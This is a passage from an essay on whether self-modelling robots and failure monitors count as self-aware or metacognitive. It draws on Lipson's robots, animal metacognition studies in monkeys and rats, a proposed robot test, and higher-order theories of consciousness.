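Calling a controller metacognitive claims much less than calling it conscious. Metacognition is something a system does, so experiments can test for it. Consciousness, in the sense that philosophers find hardest to explain, means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain, and there is no accepted test for it in machines. People use "self-awareness" for almost anything in between, including a robot's prediction of where its hand will go.

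### The case for self-awareness by degrees

In *Curious About Consciousness?*, a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, Lipson made the best case for the claim. He argued that a system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree, depending on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. He regards "Where is my hand going to move?" as the same question as "Why am I here?", only over a shorter period.

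This definition has the advantage that engineers can measure what it describes. The four-jointed arm's self-model predicted that the gripper would land within 4 centimetres of a target. After the researchers fitted a deformed part, the gripper might land 16 centimetres away. That gap shows that the self-model is wrong before the robot has found a correction.

Psychology gives the idea some support. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes a "minimal self", the sense of owning one's body and causing one's own movements. Human infants seem to have it, and it requires no ability to reflect on oneself. The paper also cites a proposal that a very wide range of animals have an elementary sense of self because they can distinguish the effects of their own movements from other changes around them. If self-awareness comes in degrees, learning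 what one's own commands do is a reasonable place to start. But robots still lack much of what seems to support the minimal self in animals. Few have skin over their whole body, and they have almost nothing like hunger or breathing to sense.

The definition also includes some unlikely systems. Lipson's group simulated a bridge with vibration sensors that are used to build a picture of its frame and reveal weak joints. Lipson accepted that the bridge has a self-image "in a primitive sense". The cabin-pressure valve in Isermann's example would also qualify, because a model of its motor runs alongside the real one.

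Lipson's benchmark for a learned self-model is the model that an engineer writes by hand. If a more accurate self-model makes a robot more self-aware, this comparison also has a strange result: a factory robot with an excellent handwritten model is more self-aware than an arm that learned a rougher model of itself. A defender could require the robot to learn its model, but that new condition needs its own argument.

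The definition can still be useful for comparing robots, but calling a robot "self-aware" under it means little more than that the robot has an accurate self-model. Any claim that such models lead to human self-awareness therefore needs separate evidence. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that modelling the body and modelling the mind were "all the same thing", but called this a hypothesis. Lipson also said that expecting the work to reach human-level cognition was "completely a leap of faith".

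### Models of the body, the controller and the monitor

Most robots whose makers have called them self-aware model only their own bodies. Nolte and colleagues sensibly exclude such models from metacognition. Knowing the length of one's arms is useful self-knowledge, but it isn't knowledge of one's own thinking.

The case for self-reflection is stronger for the two-controller robot because its second controller models the first. The case is also stronger for Ziegler and colleagues' program, which models how a walking policy reacts to its sensors, although they make no claim about self-awareness.

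A fuller kind of self-reflection would also cover the monitor itself. People can learn to distrust their own confidence, for instance after repeatedly feeling sure about directions and getting lost. The metacognitive loop does this to a small extent when it lowers its estimate that one of its own responses will work. The reflective controller of 2009 has no model of itself, and neither does SAFE, the monitor that uses a policy's internal features. SAFE did badly on a real arm in unfamiliar conditions, where a program that had learned when SAFE's scores were unreliable could have ignored them.

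### Knowing oneself the way one knows another robot

People usually seem to know their own thoughts in a way that nobody else can. A friend has to watch your behaviour to find out that you are thinking about lunch, but you don't. Philosophers call this privileged access.

The reflective controller has no such access, because it learns about the innate controller only from recorded inputs and outputs. If an engineer secretly connected it to a different robot's controller, it would follow the same procedure and could design filters for that robot just as well. The "self" in "self-model" means only that the modelled controller is in the same robot.

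Lipson's group used similar methods on other robots. After one robot learned to predict another's path well enough to set a trap, Lipson called this "basically mind reading". The abstract of the 2011 talk treats a machine's models of itself and of other machines as parts of the same project.

In a later experiment at Columbia, described by Craig (2021) in Columbia Magazine, an observer, a computer with an overhead camera, watched a small robot chase green dots around obstacles. Some dots appeared behind barriers, where the camera could see them but the robot could not. After several examples, the observer correctly predicted that the robot would not pursue those dots. Boyuan Chen, one of the engineers, took this as a sign that the observer could separate its own view from the robot's. It may instead have learned a simpler rule, that robots don't chase dots behind barriers. The engineers did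 not claim that the observer was self-aware.

According to the argument from access, self-reflection gives a system a different kind of knowledge about itself than it has about others. The reflective controller has no such knowledge, so by this argument it does not show self-reflection.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers would reject the first step. On his account, people learn much of what they think by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others. Some well-known experiments support this. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) cites work by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people lack direct access to many causes of their own judgements and sometimes invent explanations afterwards. It also cites a study of "choice blindness", in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenters secretly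 handed some of them the other photograph. Many of those participants then gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

If Carruthers is right, a robot can learn about itself from the outside and still show self-reflection, but this doesn't help the two-controller robot much. A person interpreting their own mind can draw on inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as behaviour. They also have concepts such as belief and mistake, which they can apply to themselves and others. The reflective controller, by contrast, has a network of 62 numbers that converts light readings into steering. On Carruthers's view, it lacks a rich enough interpretation, and more recordings of lights and steering would not supply one.

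The robot's access is also slightly better than the argument suggests, because the reflective controller receives the exact sensor readings and steering outputs. An observer across the room would have to estimate these, but another robot connected by cable could receive them too.

### Whether the self-model does any work

Koch offers a less demanding standard that does not refer to experience. By this standard, a system changes itself reflexively, rather than blindly, if its representation of what it is changing helps determine the change.

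The two-controller robot meets this standard. Its program tests possible filters on its model of the damaged controller, so a different model would lead to different filters. T3VF is closer to a blind change. It adjusts a policy by calculating which change would reduce the policy's prediction errors, but it has no description of the policy's rules or of what is wrong with them.

Koch adds that the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the innate controller alone, it did not modify itself, because something outside it changed its inputs. If the system includes both controllers, then the system modified itself. Including both does not give the innate controller any new self-knowledge.

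SAFE's success shows that a policy's internal features contain information about coming failures. But Koch warns that even if an experimenter can extract information from a network, the network may not use it as a description of itself. The frozen policy continues with its plan regardless of what SAFE detects.

In *AI Awareness*, a review of mostly functional abilities in AI systems, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction. They describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors. They regard this monitoring as passive because the subsystem can't use an internal evaluation to change the car's main processes. By that standard, ReAP is passive because it only records alarms, but the two-controller robot is not. Li and colleagues also caution that a computational self-model is not the same as subjective self-awareness. Koch likewise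 rejects inferring experience from self-representation.

### Reacting to an error and knowing about it

A monitor can use an error signal without representing the error as its own. For example, the lamp robot's classical fault detector compares predicted and measured turning rates, but nothing in that calculation represents the worn motor as belonging to this robot rather than another.

Researchers have faced the same problem with animals. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An uncertain monkey might look for more information without knowing that it is uncertain. Carruthers and his colleagues suggest that such animals may be weighing a risk, or reacting to curiosity or to anxiety, which an animal can act on without thinking about its own ignorance.

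Other theorists argue for a less demanding, procedural form of metacognition, in which feelings of confidence or uncertainty guide behaviour without any concept of knowledge or belief. Theorists disagree about whether this counts as metacognition.

Theories of procedural metacognition set a lower bar, which helps the defenders of robot metacognition. The reflective controller may treat the innate controller as its own just by being connected to it, because its filters change that controller's behaviour and no other. Similarly, an animal can pull its paw out of a fire without a concept of ownership. But these theories concern feelings, and a robot's alarm score may have the same effect on behaviour without feeling like anything. Wortham and Bryson are careful to use quotation marks when they write that their second planner "notices" a problem, although their abstract calls the combined system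 aware of its own operation.

### Monkeys and rats that decline difficult tests

Animals can't describe their uncertainty, so researchers give them a way to act on it. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed monkeys an image and tested their memory of it after a delay. On two thirds of trials, the monkeys could take the test or decline it, and on the other third they had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food pellet.

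The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. If they had declined at random, their accuracy would have been the same on both. They also declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them an image, so they had nothing to remember.

In a similar experiment, described in Scientific American's *Rat-Think* (2007), rats had to classify sounds as short (2 to 3.6 seconds) or long (4.4 to 8 seconds). They could decline the test for a small reward, and did so more often when a sound's length was close to the boundary between short and long. They were also less accurate on these sounds when they couldn't decline.

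The rats' behaviour has a simpler explanation. Suppose every response has a strength that depends on past rewards. A 2-second sound gives the "short" response a strength of 0.9, but a 3.6-second sound gives it only 0.3, because rats often get that sound wrong. Declining always earns a small reward, so its strength is 0.4 for every sound. A rat that makes the strongest response will answer "short" to the first sound and decline the second, without judging its own knowledge. This can also explain the difference in accuracy. The same sound may seem slightly longer or shorter each time, and the rat declines when it seems close to the middle of the range, so the tests it accepts are easier.

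Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, accepted this objection, although they had run the rat experiment themselves. They concluded that simple mechanisms could explain the data from the methods then in use. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) used formal models to show that rewarding an animal directly for declining leaves the results open to this kind of explanation. But Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, argued that associations do not explain some of the field's important results well.

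Better controls have since strengthened the case for some species. Hampton's monkeys had to accept or decline each test before it appeared, so they couldn't respond to how difficult it looked. Other researchers delayed all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, which makes it harder to associate declining with a particular image. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) tested whether monkeys would carry the behaviour over to new situations. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images and had to recall which of two had come first. They were less accurate, and more likely to decline the test, when the two had appeared close together.

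An animal may also decline by default when no answer attracts it strongly. If so, offering a better reward for the right answer should make it answer at once instead of checking, which researchers can test. When apes could look into tubes to find hidden food, a better reward made them look more often, even when they already knew where the food was. This is the opposite of the prediction, although the apes may simply have enjoyed looking at the food.

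Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear. A recent study of six rhesus monkeys, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, found accurate judgements both before and during memory tests. These findings do not answer Perner's question of whether the monkeys know that they are uncertain.

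*Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) describes monkeys that were more confident about high-contrast images even though contrast did not affect their accuracy. Their confidence must have been based partly on different information than their answers were. Impairing part of the prefrontal cortex can also damage monkeys' judgements about what they remember while leaving the memories intact.

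### A comparable test for a robot

As a basic test of self-reflection, psychologists often measure how reliably people give correct answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones. Gu and colleagues scored SAFE, a robot monitor, in almost the same way, and it did much better than guessing on familiar simulated tasks.

SAFE's results have the same weakness as the rats' results, because its very early alarms may only reflect which tasks or starting positions usually go badly. A better test would remove that cue. It could proceed as follows:

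1. The robot looks at a scene, and a shutter then covers its camera. The robot can attempt the task for 10 points, with nothing for failure, or decline for 6. Attempting pays only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. On a third of trials it has to attempt the task.
2. The researchers use objects and rooms that were absent from the monitor's training, and delay the results until the end of a block of trials.
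3. They secretly weaken the policy, for example by adding noise inside its network, while keeping the scenes the same. A monitor that has only learned which scenes are difficult will decline as often as before. One that monitors the policy should decline more often. This is the counterpart of testing a monkey that has seen no image.
4. They repeat identical scenes. As Sheng and colleagues' hammer task showed, the same scene can end in success or failure, so the scene alone can't predict the result. The monitor would give its confidence after the policy had chosen a plan, since the runs don't differ before then.
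5. They train a second monitor on the same episodes but give it only the video.

The last comparison uses a distinction from Hampton's 2019 paper between private signals that guide metacognition and public ones, such as visible hesitation, which an observer could use as well as the animal can. If a monitor with access to the policy's network does no better than one with only a video, the private signals have not improved the monitoring.

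In a rough comparison using OpenVLA, SAFE, which uses the policy's internal features, was about 5 points more accurate than ReAP's detector, which uses camera images. Access to these internal features may therefore help a little, but the two monitors also differed in design and training.

Another possible test is to remove the self-model. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an artificial agent with a component that represents its internal state. If that component supports metacognition, removing it should make the agent's confidence less accurate without reducing its skill at the task. Monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex show a similar pattern. But the researchers chose agents whose policies could bypass the self-model, so the design largely guaranteed that they would keep their skill. The same test would be even less informative for a robot with a separate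 monitor. Switching off SAFE can't make a frozen policy worse, because the policy never receives SAFE's output.

Machines have an advantage over animals as subjects because researchers can examine every connection in an artificial neural network, which is impossible in a living monkey. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (2022) describes such a network that evolved metamemory, the monitoring of one's own memory.

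### What higher-order theories require

Some theories of consciousness make self-monitoring central. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines higher-order thought theory as the view that a mental state, such as perceiving a red apple, is conscious if and only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. It also suggests that an AI system that can audit its own internal states to explain its workings would effectively have a higher-order thought mechanism. This is the strongest theoretical support for the robot makers' claims.

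The theory still requires more than error correction. The two-controller robot would need a state that counts as perceiving blue light, and it isn't clear that a brightness reading between two circuits does. It would also need to represent itself as perceiving blue. Its self-model predicts how steering depends on light, which describes the controller's behaviour rather than its current perception. The second controller can make red readings look blue without anything in the robot representing that it is now seeing the wrong colour.

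The theory is controversial. In this theory, a perception needs a higher-order thought to become conscious. If that thought also had to be conscious, it would need another thought above it, and the series would never end. David Rosenthal, who developed the theory, holds that being conscious of a state makes that state conscious, even if the higher-order thought involved is unconscious. If he is right, a robot would not need an endless stack of controllers, but critics find it hard to see why adding one unconscious process to another should produce experience.

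*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) objects that many neural networks estimate confidence in their own outputs, and some have explicit metacognitive components, yet it is implausible that they have higher-order experiences. Defenders can reply that a confidence estimate is usually about an answer, such as a 70 per cent chance that a picture shows a cat, not about the system's own state of seeing. The objection therefore works well against the idea that any self-monitoring is enough, but less well against the stricter theory.

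Butlin and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness in 2023, taking them from several theories to avoid relying on one. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no indicator proves it. One of the indicators from higher-order theories is monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. Ziegler and colleagues' program does something similar when it identifies a faulty sensor.

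Another indicator, HOT-3, is much more demanding. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as agency guided by a general system that forms beliefs, chooses actions, and updates those beliefs through metacognitive monitoring. The paper reports evidence for this in language models, but states that it tests only one indicator and does not assess whether the models are conscious.

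The requirement differs from error correction mostly because of the word "general". A walking robot that met it could form the belief that its left thigh encoder was unreliable and use that belief wherever it was relevant. For example, it might take a flatter route, decline to carry hot soup, or tell a mechanic which part to check. Ziegler and colleagues' program uses its diagnosis only to replace the encoder's reading.
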